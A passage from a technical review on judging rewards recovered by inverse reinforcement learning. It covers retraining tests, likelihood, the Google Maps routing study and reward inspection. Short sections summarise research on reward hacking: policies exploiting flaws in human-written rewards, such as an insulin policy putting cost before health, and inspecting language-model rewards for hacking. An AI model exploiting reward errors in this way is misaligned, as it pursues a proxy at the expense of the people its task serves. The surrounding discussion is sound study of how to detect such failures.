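$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $g$ is the reward term and $h$ is a potential. Either $f$ or $g$ will do, since they differ only by shaping. The in-loop policy's own training signal, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, will not, because it is zero on every step once the discriminator's output is one half everywhere.

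Running the IRL method with several seeds measures how often it returns a usable reward, while training new policies with several seeds measures how reliably one reward trains an agent. Ten rewards with five policies each give 50 returns, but these are not independent because each group of five shares a reward. Suppose that average returns differ between rewards with a standard deviation of 20, and that policies trained on the same reward differ with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the overall mean is then $\sqrt{20^2/10 + 10^2/50}$, or about 6.5. Treating all 50 returns as independent would understate it as about 3.2. Training more policies on the same ten rewards would not reduce the standard error below about 6.3.

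### How an in-loop policy can hide a bad reward

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, explain the gap between in-loop and retrained policies by describing IRL as a game. One player picks a reward $f$ that makes the expert look better than the learner, and the other picks a policy $\pi$ that closes the gap:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\; J_f(\pi_E) - J_f(\pi).$$

Classical methods, such as the original maximum entropy IRL, test each new reward by training a policy on it to completion. GAIL and AIRL save computation by alternating between small changes to the reward and small changes to the policy. Their final reward therefore only has to correct the current policy's remaining mistakes. A new policy trained from scratch gets only this final reward, without the earlier ones that shaped the original policy.

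This can happen with Reward 2 in the three-state example, which wrongly gives 1.5 in A. Suppose a method arrives at Reward 2 after training on earlier versions of the reward has already led the in-loop policy to go right in every state. The table shows the return under Reward 2 for each first step from B, if the agent then follows its current policy.

| Current policy | Left from B | Right from B |
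|---|---|---|
| In-loop policy, right everywhere | 8.64 | 9 |
| New policy, random | 8.17 | 7.35 |

For the in-loop agent, stepping left once lowers the recovered return, because its policy would leave A immediately. It therefore never visits A or discovers that staying there gives more recovered reward. It keeps going right and earns a true return of 9. A new agent gets a higher recovered return by going left from the start, learns to stay in A, and ends with a true return of 0.

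A classical method would revise Reward 2. It would compute the optimal policy for that reward, find that the agent settles in A, where the demonstrator never goes, and lower the reward in A.

For both AIRL rewards in the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, the policy trained during reward learning performed well, but a new policy trained from scratch on the recovered reward performed poorly.

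### More in-loop training, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes retraining fail. They learned rewards from preferences instead of demonstrations, so their results apply to IRL only by analogy, though the training loop is similar. A policy inside the loop, which they call the sampler, produces short stretches of behaviour. A simulated judge compares these in pairs and is more likely to choose the one with the higher true reward. The program fits a reward network to these choices, trains the sampler further on the new reward, and repeats.

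On HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, they varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting they learned 10 rewards and trained 5 new policies on each reward, using the same algorithm and settings as for the sampler.

Samplers that trained for longer earned higher true returns, but new policies trained on the recovered rewards earned lower true returns. A researcher who tuned the amount of training by the in-loop score would therefore have picked the rewards that worked worst for training a new policy.

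McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparison data explain the result. A sampler that trains for 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of its comparisons are between two good stretches of running. With 1 million steps, the comparisons cover the whole range from poor to good. A reward network trained on few examples of poor behaviour may give little guidance to a new policy, which begins by behaving poorly. The recorded comparisons fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately, for example by adding poor behaviour to the 8-million-step data. Termination bias can't be the cause, because HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length.

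The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 gridworld where the agent had to reach a corner. New policies there did about as well as their samplers or slightly better, and longer sampler training did not hurt them, even though the recovered rewards' EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a sampler in a small grid either solves each reward completely, as a classical method would, or explores too little and fails outright. In either case, a gradual decline would be unlikely.

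#### Ensembles in a gridworld

McKinney and colleagues' other gridworld has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers spent most of their time there, so the reward network was trained on little data from the outside room and sometimes gave high values to cells in it. The researchers computed a nearly optimal policy for each reward directly instead of training one by trial and error, so a weak optimiser can't explain poor results. Some of these policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns close to zero.

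Averaging five reward networks, each fitted to a different resampling of the comparisons, removed the failures. Across 20 seeds, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' performance hardly changed, so in-loop scores would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

Averaging works here because the networks give similar estimates where they have data, and their errors elsewhere differ. In the three-state example, an agent goes to A only if the reward there is above 1. If one network estimates that reward as 1.5 and the other four estimate it as 0, the average is 0.3, and a new agent goes right instead. An ensemble would not help if all five networks had the same error, which is possible when they share an architecture and most of their data.

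McKinney and colleagues caution that both tasks have simple rewards and that the changes that helped may not help in larger problems. They credit Ibarz and colleagues with an earlier test of the same kind, a half-page experiment on Atari games published in 2018. Ibarz and colleagues found retraining failures in these more complex tasks, though possibly for different reasons.

### Retraining GAIL-style rewards in MuJoCo

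Sapora and colleagues tested retraining with demonstrations, so their study is the more direct evidence about IRL. They trained experts with PPO for 50 million steps on simulated robots and gave each learner 100 expert trajectories. They used a GAIL-style method whose discriminator saw only states, then froze the discriminator's reward and trained new policies on it with PPO, using five seeds.

New policies did badly even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving at a level well below the expert's. On Ant, a four-legged robot, their true return was negative. Ant earns a bonus for each step it stays upright, so an agent that applied no force would probably have done better.

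PPO could learn these tasks, since it had produced the experts from the true reward. The problem was therefore the recovered reward, which either favoured the wrong behaviour or was too hard to learn from. Sapora and colleagues treat these as separate problems, calling retraining effective if it eventually produces a good policy and efficient if it does so with little experience.

#### Three repairs for effectiveness

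Sapora and colleagues made three changes to the training loop and called the result IRL++:

- The discriminator trains on the trajectories of all past learner policies, not just the latest. This keeps it from forgetting why it once penalised the mistakes of a beginner.
- Five learner policies and five discriminators train in parallel, and the reward is the average of the discriminators.
- The program occasionally replaces a learner policy with a new random one, less and less often as training goes on.

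Regularly resetting the policy makes the small-step method behave a little like a classical one, because each new policy has to learn from the current reward from scratch. In the three-state example, a reset policy would wander into A. The discriminator would then receive learner steps in A but no expert steps there, and would lower the reward that misled the new policy.

With enough training, IRL++ rewards produced much better policies than the original rewards did. The table shows how each change affected the correlation between the recovered and true rewards on the states the learner visited.

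| Version | One learner policy | Five learner policies |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Original with past trajectories | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Original with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Full method without past trajectories | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Resets made the largest difference. With five learner policies, adding resets alone gave almost the same correlation as the full method, and removing them from the full method lost most of the improvement. A larger reward network did not help, so the original network was probably not too small. But correlation can be misleading when rewards are equivalent, and these figures cover only the states the learner visited, so they are weaker evidence about retraining than the returns of new policies would be.

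#### Shaping for efficiency

Two rewards with the same optimal policies can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. Suppose an evaluator shapes the true reward of the three-state example, using each state's optimal value as its potential: 8.1 in A, 9 in B and 10 in C. Moving right then gives a reward of 0 in every state, while moving left gives −0.81 in A, −1.71 in B and −0.9 in C. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward would act optimally under the shaped reward, but would have no reason to leave A or B under the unshaped one.

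IRL methods that only compare the expert's return with the learner's do not favour rewards that are easier to learn from, because shaping changes both returns equally. Sapora and colleagues therefore add a shaping potential after IRL++ has finished. They find it with an evolution strategy, which tries many random variations of the potential and moves towards those that score best. Each variation's score is the area under the learning curve of a new policy trained with it. The curve is measured with the recovered reward because the true reward is assumed to be unknown. They call the complete method EvIL.

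Its policies learned faster than those trained on the IRL++ reward alone. They matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points higher than policies trained on the original reward. Shaping with the expert's value estimates, which a user would not normally have, helped on Ant but slowed learning on the other three robots. Sapora and colleagues suspect those estimates are accurate only in states the expert visits, and a new policy begins elsewhere.

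The search ran for 300 generations with 64 variations each, or 19,200 training runs. For Hopper and Walker, each run covered only the first fifth of normal training, so the total was equivalent to 3,840 full runs. That much compute makes sense only if a cheap simulator can prepare a reward for use on an expensive real robot, which is the case Sapora and colleagues have in mind. A paper that reports fast retraining with such a method should therefore also state how much compute the search used.

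#### Transfer to changed robots

Sapora and colleagues also retrained policies in environments not used for IRL. In one test, the robot took a random action 5% of the time. In the other, the sizes of its body parts and the ranges of some joints varied, with 10 versions of each robot. IRL++ did better than behavioural cloning in both tests, and EvIL did better than IRL++. Cloning got noticeably worse when the body changed, as expected, because a cloned policy can't adapt.

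The tests support the idea that a new policy trained on the recovered reward can adapt to changes that a fixed policy can't, at least when the changes are moderate. The length of Hopper's foot, for example, varied by about 10% in either direction. The task was always to move forward, so the tests don't show whether the rewards would work for a robot with a different task.

### Positive results from AIRL and f-IRL

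Other researchers reported successful retraining before these studies. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced AIRL, reports that AIRL's rewards transferred to changed environments, whereas those of ordinary IRL methods were brittle and GAIL recovered no reward. *f-IRL* (2020) presents a method that turns the expert's distribution over states into a stationary reward, meaning one that does not depend on the current learner. According to McKinney and colleagues, new policies trained on f-IRL's rewards matched the expert.

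These results don't contradict those of Sapora and colleagues, who retrained on rewards from a GAIL-style method. In such a method, the discriminator becomes flat when the learner matches the expert perfectly. f-IRL adjusts the reward to reduce a divergence between the expert's and the learner's state distributions, so its reward does not have to become flat as the learner approaches the expert. AIRL avoids the problem by keeping $f$ as the reward.

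The conflict with the maze results of Gleave and colleagues is harder to explain, because those rewards came from AIRL. Kang's conditions for AIRL to recover the reward are strict, and training for a limited time on a simulated robot may not meet them. Restricting AIRL to state-only rewards is not enough by itself, since retraining in the maze still failed with that restriction.

The purpose of each study may matter too. The AIRL and f-IRL results come from the papers that introduced those methods, and developers usually tune a new method until it works on their own tasks. Gleave and colleagues used AIRL as a source of rewards for testing a distance, so they had less reason to tune it for retraining. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to run GAIL, AIRL and f-IRL on the same demonstrations with equal tuning, then retrain on each method's rewards with the same algorithm.

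Some methods, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, avoid the loop altogether, but they need the retraining test as much as the others do. Without a loop, no in-loop score can mislead the evaluator, and the reward can't become specialised to one learner's mistakes. However, a reward fitted only to expert data can still be wrong in states that the expert never visits, as Reward 2 is in A. McKinney and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they say that another such method, which estimates the expert's distribution from expert data alone, removes the issue of retraining failures.

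### Training for longer than the method did

A retrained policy can look good at one point in training and bad later, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) found in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method starts with a flawed reward written by a person and learns a correction from preferences. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, then collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. The next correction can therefore remove whatever the policy has learned to exploit.

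Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for three simulated tasks, with three seeds each. They continued training for more steps than they had used during the repair.

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | New policy, same training length | New policy, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Vehicles could raise average speed by blocking a slip road | Near-optimal | The same or better |
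| Pandemic restrictions | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Near-optimal | Better |
| Insulin for diabetes | Put low treatment costs before the patient's health | Near-optimal | Eventually worse |

Retraining mostly worked, perhaps because the method, like classical IRL, trains a policy on each reward before revising the reward. However, this was not an IRL study, and it used only three seeds.

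The insulin result shows that a reward may be reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation. Policies trained for the original length had apparently not found the remaining errors, but those trained for longer had. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible for someone who has to use such a reward, but it limits how the reward can be used. A better algorithm might find the same errors in fewer steps, and a user without the true reward would not see the true return fall. An evaluator should therefore train well beyond the original length and plot the true return throughout.

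### Retraining language models

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, applied the test to language models. Their expert is a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the responses. They try to reconstruct that reward from the responses alone. For each prompt, the program takes one response from the expert and four from the model as it was before RLHF. A reward network $R_\theta$ learns to pick out the expert's response, assigning response $i$ the probability

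$$P(i) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(x,\tau_i)}{\sum_j \exp R_\theta(x,\tau_j)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\tau_i$ is a response. Adding a constant to every response to the same prompt changes nothing, so the data leave that constant undetermined. It is harmless, because the model only ever chooses between responses to the same prompt.

Beigi and colleagues took five existing reward models as the true rewards and trained an expert on each. Because a reconstructed reward can correlate well with the true one and still mislead a policy where it matters most, they then trained the original model on the reconstructed reward, with the same settings used for the expert. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's responses with the expert's, so a win rate of 50% would mean it favoured neither.

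| True reward | Rank correlation with reconstruction | True reward lost | Win rate against expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 0.06 | 49.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 48.9% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.16 | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM | 0.81 | 0.26 | 45.8% |

The original model won only 18.2% of its comparisons with the expert, so retraining on the reconstructed reward closed most of the gap. The average true reward rose from 2.15 to 4.41, 94% of the way to the expert's 4.55. The paper's introduction states that all five win rates are within 2% of 50%, but two are further away. Higher correlations went with better retraining results in every row, unlike in the study of rewards written by language models. However, five cases with overlapping margins of error are too few to establish a pattern.

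The similarity between the models' output distributions is less impressive because the original model was already close to the expert. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert was about 0.025, compared with 0.046 for the original model. Some of the paper's tables also differ from its text by a factor of ten on this measure, so the true rewards and win rates are better evidence.

This test was easier than retraining a robot from random weights. The new policy started from the same model as the expert did, and the reward network was trained on four of that model's responses for every expert response. The network therefore had plenty of data about the new policy's initial behaviour, which the HalfCheetah rewards may have lacked. RLHF also usually penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, so the policy had less opportunity to find unfamiliar responses that the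 reward scored wrongly. A good result therefore shows only that the reward works from that starting point, although the choice of a pretrained model is reasonable, since no one would train a language model from random weights for this purpose.

Beigi and colleagues also compared their method with two that don't learn a separate reward. Imitating the expert's responses by supervised training gave a win rate of 38.5%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the expert's responses over the original model's, reached 49.6%, slightly better than the reconstructed reward's average. Beigi and colleagues still wanted a separate reward to inspect for signs of reward hacking, and to do that they needed to know that it could produce the expert's behaviour.

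### Separating a bad reward from a weak optimiser

A low true return after retraining can mean that the reward is wrong or that the new agent failed to optimise it. The most useful control is an agent trained on the true reward with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps. If that agent also fails, as a new agent would in the row of 100 states, the test can't show that the recovered reward is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues include such an agent and scale their results so that it scores 1. This agent is often a fairer reference for retraining than the expert, who may have had more training.

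A new agent trained on a recovered reward can score higher than the control. Under Reward 1, the shaped reward from the three-state example, the best action in every state also has the highest immediate reward, so a new agent could learn from it faster than from the true reward and score above 1 when training is short.

Comparing the new policy's return with the expert's under the recovered reward helps check whether optimisation succeeded. The expert's behaviour shows that its return is achievable, so a successful optimiser should at least match it.

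| New policy's return under the recovered reward | New policy's true return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At least the expert's | High | The reward works for this optimiser and training length |
| At least the expert's | Low | The reward overvalues bad behaviour |
| Below the expert's | Low | The optimiser fell short, and the reward may also be wrong |
| Below the expert's | High | Training is incomplete, and the true return may still fall |

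The second row shows the new agent trained on Reward 2. It earns 13.5 under that reward, more than the expert's 9, but its true return is 0. The third row shows the beginner in the line of 100 states. It earns nothing in 200 steps, while an expert who walked straight to the end would earn 101.

When the optimiser falls short, the evaluator should try a different algorithm and train for longer. If the true return rises, the original test was too short or the reward was badly shaped. If the recovered return rises while the true return falls, the agent is exploiting errors in the reward. EvIL gives a third check, which is to add a potential to the reward. Potential shaping can't change which policies are optimal, so if it improves the final true return, the optimiser caused at least part of the earlier shortfall.

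Evaluators should report how good the policies become separately from how quickly they learn. Suppose policies trained on one reward improve steadily and reach 95% of the control's return after 10 million steps, while policies trained on another reach 70% after 1 million and then stop improving. Over the first 5 million steps, the average return is about 24% of the control's for the first reward and 63% for the second, although the first eventually produces the better policy. A clearer report would give the return at a fixed, late point and the number of steps needed to reach a stated level, such as 90% of the control's return. Runs that never reach that level should stay in the results, marked as failures, because averaging only the successful runs would make policies trained on an unreliable reward appear to learn quickly.

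Claims about transfer need the same controls in the changed environment. A new robot body may be harder to control under any reward, so the evaluator should train an agent on the true reward there too. Running the cloned policy unchanged shows how much of the task needed no adaptation.

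## Judging a recovered reward when the true one is unknown

An evaluator who has only recordings of people or animals can't compute an expected value difference or a distance from the true reward. The remaining tests compare the recovered reward's predictions with what the evaluator can observe, such as what a person did next or which of two attempts went better. These tests can show that a reward is wrong, but a reward that passes them may still be wrong, because several rewards may make the same predictions.

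### Held-out likelihood

The evaluator sets some demonstrations aside, runs the IRL method on the rest, and checks how well the recovered reward predicts the withheld behaviour. This requires solving the environment for the recovered reward $\hat R$ and converting the action values into probabilities with the assumed behavioural model. The score is the average log probability of the $N$ withheld actions:

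$$\mathcal{L}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\hat R}(a_i \mid s_i).$$

A perfect log-likelihood is 0, and guessing evenly between two actions scores −0.69 per action. Many papers report the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. The evaluator should withhold whole trajectories, or all the data from some people, because neighbouring steps of one trajectory are too similar to split fairly between training and test data.

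In the three-state example, suppose the withheld demonstration goes right from B and then stays in C for 19 steps. The table shows scores for Boltzmann-rational predictions at two noise levels. The clone's probabilities come from action counts in one earlier demonstration of the same kind, with one imaginary observation of each action added so that no probability is zero.

| Source of the predictions | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ |
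|---|---|---|
| True reward or Reward 1 | −0.33 | −0.011 |
| Reward 3 | −0.34 | −0.011 |
| Reward 2 | −0.91 | −2.09 |
| Guessing | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Reward 2 does worse than guessing at both noise levels, although it is correct on every step of the demonstration. If Reward 2 were the true reward, the demonstrator would have gone to A to earn 1.5 per step, so its absence from A is evidence against Reward 2. But if the evaluator solves the problem over only the recorded states, the planner cannot enter A, and Reward 2 gets the same score as the true reward.

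Cloning predicts better than even the true reward at $\beta = 1$ but worse at $\beta = 5$, because this demonstrator makes no mistakes. An evaluator should therefore fit the noise level on separate data before comparing a reward with a clone. If the clone still predicts much better, the reward or the behavioural model is probably missing something that affects the person's choices. If the two predict equally well, the test gives no reason to prefer the reward.

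Simple heuristics, such as predicting that a driver will take the fastest route, are also necessary baselines. High accuracy may mean only that the driver had few choices. On a motorway with no exits, for example, any method can predict the next road segment.

A good likelihood can also come from a wrong behavioural model, as with the demonstrator who looked only two steps ahead.

### Why equivalent rewards tie

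Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review IRL for travel behaviour and give a formula that explains why some rewards always tie. For a trip from $s_0$ to a destination $d$, the probability of a complete route $\sigma$ with $T$ steps is

$$p(\sigma \mid s_0, d) = \exp\left\{\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0)\right)\right\}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the amount of noise, and $V(s_0)$ makes the probabilities of all routes add up to 1. The formula assumes a maximum-entropy traveller, deterministic moves, no discounting and a trip that ends at the destination.

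Shaping the reward with a potential that is zero at the destination lowers the total reward of every route from $s_0$ by $\Phi(s_0)$. It lowers $V(s_0)$ by the same amount, so no probability changes. Scaling the reward and $\mu$ by the same factor also leaves the probabilities unchanged. More withheld data from the same environment therefore can't distinguish between these rewards.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the traveller's choices when trips vary in length. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every road segment lowers the total for a 50-segment route by 20 more than the total for a 30-segment route, so the traveller becomes more likely to take the shorter one. An evaluator can ignore the constant only if all the alternatives have the same number of steps or, as in the three-state example, continue forever with discounting.

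### Predicting behaviour in new situations

In a harder test, the evaluator keeps the recovered reward fixed and changes the goal, the map or the dynamics. The evaluator then plans again with that reward and compares the result with what people do in the new situation. This can distinguish rewards that scored equally well in the original situation. In the altered three-state example, where moving right in C leads to A, a person pursuing the true reward would shuttle between B and C. Planning with the version of Reward 1 stored as one number per state and action would instead predict that the person circles through all three states.

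A failed prediction alone doesn't show that the recovered reward is wrong. The error may be in the evaluator's model of the new dynamics or of how people plan. People may also need time to notice the change, as when drivers head for a closed road on the first day of roadworks.

A successful prediction is evidence only about the kind of change that the evaluator tested. Tran and colleagues give the example of a traveller who avoids a toll road. The detour could reflect the price, a school deadline, lack of a vehicle, poor information, congestion or a gap in the GPS record. A flexible reward could incorporate any of these and predict the next ordinary weekday correctly, but fail when the toll changes. Tran and colleagues accept withheld trips as evidence about the same people on the same network, but they ask for actual interventions or data whose true parameters are known to support claims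 about preferences.

### The Google Maps study

The largest published test of this kind uses driving routes. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) modelled the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. Each destination creates a slightly different MDP, but they all share the same reward. The data came from two weeks of trips, split by date into 110 million training routes and 10 million evaluation routes.

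The main metric is the share of trips where the highest-reward route exactly matches the one the person took. A second metric, overlap, is the number of road segments the two routes share divided by the number in either route. The table gives the worldwide results for driving.

| Method | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
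| IRL | 49.6% | 72.1% |

IRL raised the match rate by 6.8 percentage points over the tuned baseline, a relative gain of about 16%. Google's announcement, Barnes (2023), *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, also reports a 24% gain in "global" match rate for mopeds and other two-wheelers. But according to the paper, worldwide data on two-wheelers were unavailable. In the nine cities used for smaller experiments, the two-wheeler match rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

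This is strong evidence that the learned reward predicts new trips on known roads. It is weaker evidence that the reward transfers to new maps, because the best model learns a separate value for each road segment, and those values can't be applied to roads it has never seen. Barnes and colleagues also tested models trained for one region in other regions, and the models did worse there. They attribute the drop to local preferences, but errors specific to one region's map data could have the same effect.

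The study has no cloning baseline. Barnes and colleagues argue that a learned policy would need many more parameters to handle every destination and would be too slow to run for each request. These are good reasons for a company to prefer a reward, but they do not establish whether a clone would have predicted the routes equally well.

Another difficulty is that the trips came from people using the app's navigation. A driver who follows the suggested route reveals little about their own preferences, which Tran and colleagues list as a limitation. Drivers following suggestions may also have helped the existing baseline, if it resembled the system that made them.

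The choice of metric changed which reward looked better. The next table compares three reward models, all trained with the same IRL algorithm, in the nine cities.

| Reward model | Negative log-likelihood | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.59 | 46.3% |
| Separate value for each road | 26.75 | 49.3% |
| Both added together | 2.88 | 50.3% |

The separate values produced more exact matches than the network but a far worse likelihood. If a model gives almost no probability to a few routes, they can ruin its average log-likelihood, while exact match depends only on the top route. Exact-match rate is the better measure if the system will recommend one route, and likelihood is better if it will simulate a varied population. Exact match also counts an equally good side street as a failure.

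The choice of reward model affected route matching more than the choice of algorithm. With both parts of the reward, maximum entropy IRL matched 50.1% of driving routes and the new algorithm matched 50.3%. With a simple linear reward, the two algorithms matched 45.2% and 45.5%.

In a separate 2023 study, Zhao and Liang tested new destinations more directly. Tran and colleagues report that the pair trained a reward on Shanghai taxi trips and predicted routes to destinations excluded from training. In their review, which covers work up to August 2026, Tran and colleagues found little evidence about responses to real interventions or transfer between road networks.

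### Ranking trajectories of known quality

An evaluator who doesn't know the true reward may still know which of two trajectories is better, for instance because a robot finished the task in one and dropped the object in the other. The evaluator can then test the recovered reward by summing it along each trajectory and counting how often the better one gets the higher total. Guessing would score 50%, and a score well below that shows that the recovered reward is wrong if the better trajectories are labeled correctly and the trajectories are comparable.

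The next table shows the results of the test on the three-state example for three sets of trajectories. The first set has three trajectories that start in B: one goes to C and stays there, one moves back and forth between B and C, and one goes to A and stays there. The second set leaves out the trajectory that stays in A. The third set has one trajectory from each starting state, all from an agent that always goes right.

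| Reward | All three plans from B | Without staying in A | Different starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 3 of 3 pairs | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Reward 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |

Only the first set ranks the rewards correctly. The second set contains no trajectory that could show that Reward 2 is wrong. The third set makes Reward 1 look wrong when it isn't, because shaping changes a trajectory's total reward by an amount that depends on the start state. The compared trajectories should therefore start in the same state and, to avoid termination bias, have the same length.

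Easy pairs make the test uninformative, because almost any reward can separate an expert from an agent that moves at random. The set should therefore include near misses, such as a run that looks skilful until the agent drops the object at the end. The trajectories should also be new to the method, because an adversarial method has already trained a classifier to separate the expert's steps from the learner's.

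The labels also need a clear meaning. Tran and colleagues suggest incidents, violations and detours as possible sources of labels for travel data, but want each label tied to a stated objective or constraint. If the evaluator labels trips as good because they were fast, a reward that correctly captures a preference for safe roads will score badly on the test.

### Asking people to judge the behaviour

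People can recognise bad behaviour that no one thought to label. The evaluator trains a new policy on the frozen reward, records it, and shows judges pairs of recordings without saying which policy produced which. The set should include recordings of the demonstrator and of a behaviour-cloned policy, so that readers can see how much of the difference judges would notice even without the recovered reward. Estimating a preference rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 independent comparisons. Repeated answers from the same judge are not independent, so a study with few judges needs more comparisons.

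This test would catch Reward 2 immediately if the judges watched a newly trained agent, but perhaps not if they watched the in-loop policy.

Judges evaluate the policy rather than the reward, so their disliking a policy doesn't necessarily mean the reward is wrong. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) points out that a poor policy may also come from a failure of reinforcement learning. Judges also see only the situations in the recordings, and they may prefer smooth movement to movement that achieves the goal. Their tastes can differ from the demonstrator's. For example, a judge may mark down a cyclist's detour around a hill. Asking the demonstrators reduces this problem, although people can't always explain or recognise their own habits.

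A live experiment judges a reward by how people use the product rather than by their opinions. Barnes reports that the Google Maps reward produced "intuitive wins" for users in live A/B experiments, which give different users different versions of a product. The announcement includes no numbers, so readers can't tell how large or reliable the improvement was.

### Inspecting the reward itself

The tests so far treat the reward as a black box. Michaud and colleagues instead examined how reward functions compute their outputs. They trained neural networks by regression to predict the true reward of steps an expert took. This is easier than IRL, which is done without the true values, so they expected these networks to have fewer faults than rewards inferred from human behaviour.

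They made saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output. For small grids, they calculated how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the reward. For Atari games, they blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded the change in the reward. They used the maps to form hypotheses, then tested these on inputs they built by hand.

In their coin-flip environment, a goal appears at random in one of two corners of an 11-by-11 grid, and the agent earns 1 when it covers the goal. A correct reward has to find the goal in the image before the move and check whether the agent covers it in the image after. The saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it returned 0 if a goal was visible there and 1 otherwise. This works in training, where the goal disappears from view only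 when the agent covers it. The handmade inputs supported the guess:

| Change to the input | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | Negative |

Despite the wrong outputs, when Michaud and colleagues trained new agents in a grid with two goals, agents trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, so reaching a goal was still the best plan. They argue, but did not test, that the learned reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removed every goal, because the agent would go straight to that object.

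The Atari results also show that a real fault in how a reward is computed may have little effect on the policy. In the submarine game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display, and its output became much noisier when researchers removed the display. With the display removed, a new agent trained on the learned reward earned 540 points, or 58% of what an agent trained on the true reward earned. With the display present, the figures were 712 points and 41%. The paper gives only one value for each case, so the rise from 41% to 58% may be chance, but the results give no sign that removing the display made the learned reward less useful.

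Inspection can therefore show what a reward depends on, but the evaluator still has to plan with the reward to learn whether the dependence matters. Shaping can also cause false alarms, because it makes a correct reward such as Reward 1 easy to misread. The evaluator can remove the shaping by converting the reward to EPIC's canonical form before inspecting it. Michaud and colleagues suggest EPIC as a starting point for better inspection methods.

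A newer method explains rewards by contrasting trajectories. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, pair part of an agent's trajectory with an alternative that starts in the same state, and show the average reward of each. They search for short, similar and realistic pairs with very different rewards. They applied the method to a reward that adversarial IRL had learned in a grid representing a burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire.

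Wehner and colleagues tested whether the pairs were informative by training a neural network on them to predict the rewards of unseen trajectories. Its predictions improved but were still imperfect. The network stood in for a human reader, so the result doesn't show that people would understand the reward better. An explanation can also be accurate even if the recovered reward is wrong. And because the method shows average rewards, two equivalent rewards can produce different explanations.

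In the Google Maps study, Barnes and colleagues inspected the road segments with the largest learned corrections and found errors in the map. One segment was in Nottingham, where the map marked a route as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. The IRL method had learned a large positive correction for that segment from the drivers who used it. Another segment, in Spokane, had a large negative correction because the map wrongly marked it as drivable. Both corrections reflect map errors rather than drivers' preferences. A reward can improve predictions by correcting the environment model, which makes it useful for routing but misleading as an account of what drivers want.

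### Reporting the spread when many rewards fit

After all these tests, many rewards may remain. The feasible set is the set of rewards that explain the behaviour under a given behavioural model. Reporting predictions from only one of these rewards hides how much the predictions vary across the set.

Suppose an evaluator of the three-state example knows that the reward is 0 in B and 1 in C, but doesn't know the reward $x$ in A. An optimal demonstrator who starts in B goes right whenever $x$ is below 1, so the demonstrations rule out Reward 2, where $x$ is 1.5. An agent that starts in A should leave if $x$ is below 0.9 and stay if it is above. If every value of $x$ from −1 to 1 is equally likely, the agent should leave under 95% of the feasible rewards, or 90% if the range is 0 to 1.

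Bayesian methods can produce the same kind of report for larger problems. The evaluator draws many rewards from the posterior, plans with each one, and reports either the share of rewards that predict each action or the range of outcomes. This is better than reporting the spread of the reward values, because two equivalent rewards can have very different values. The evaluator also has to state the prior, since it can change the answer, just as the choice between the two ranges for $x$ does.

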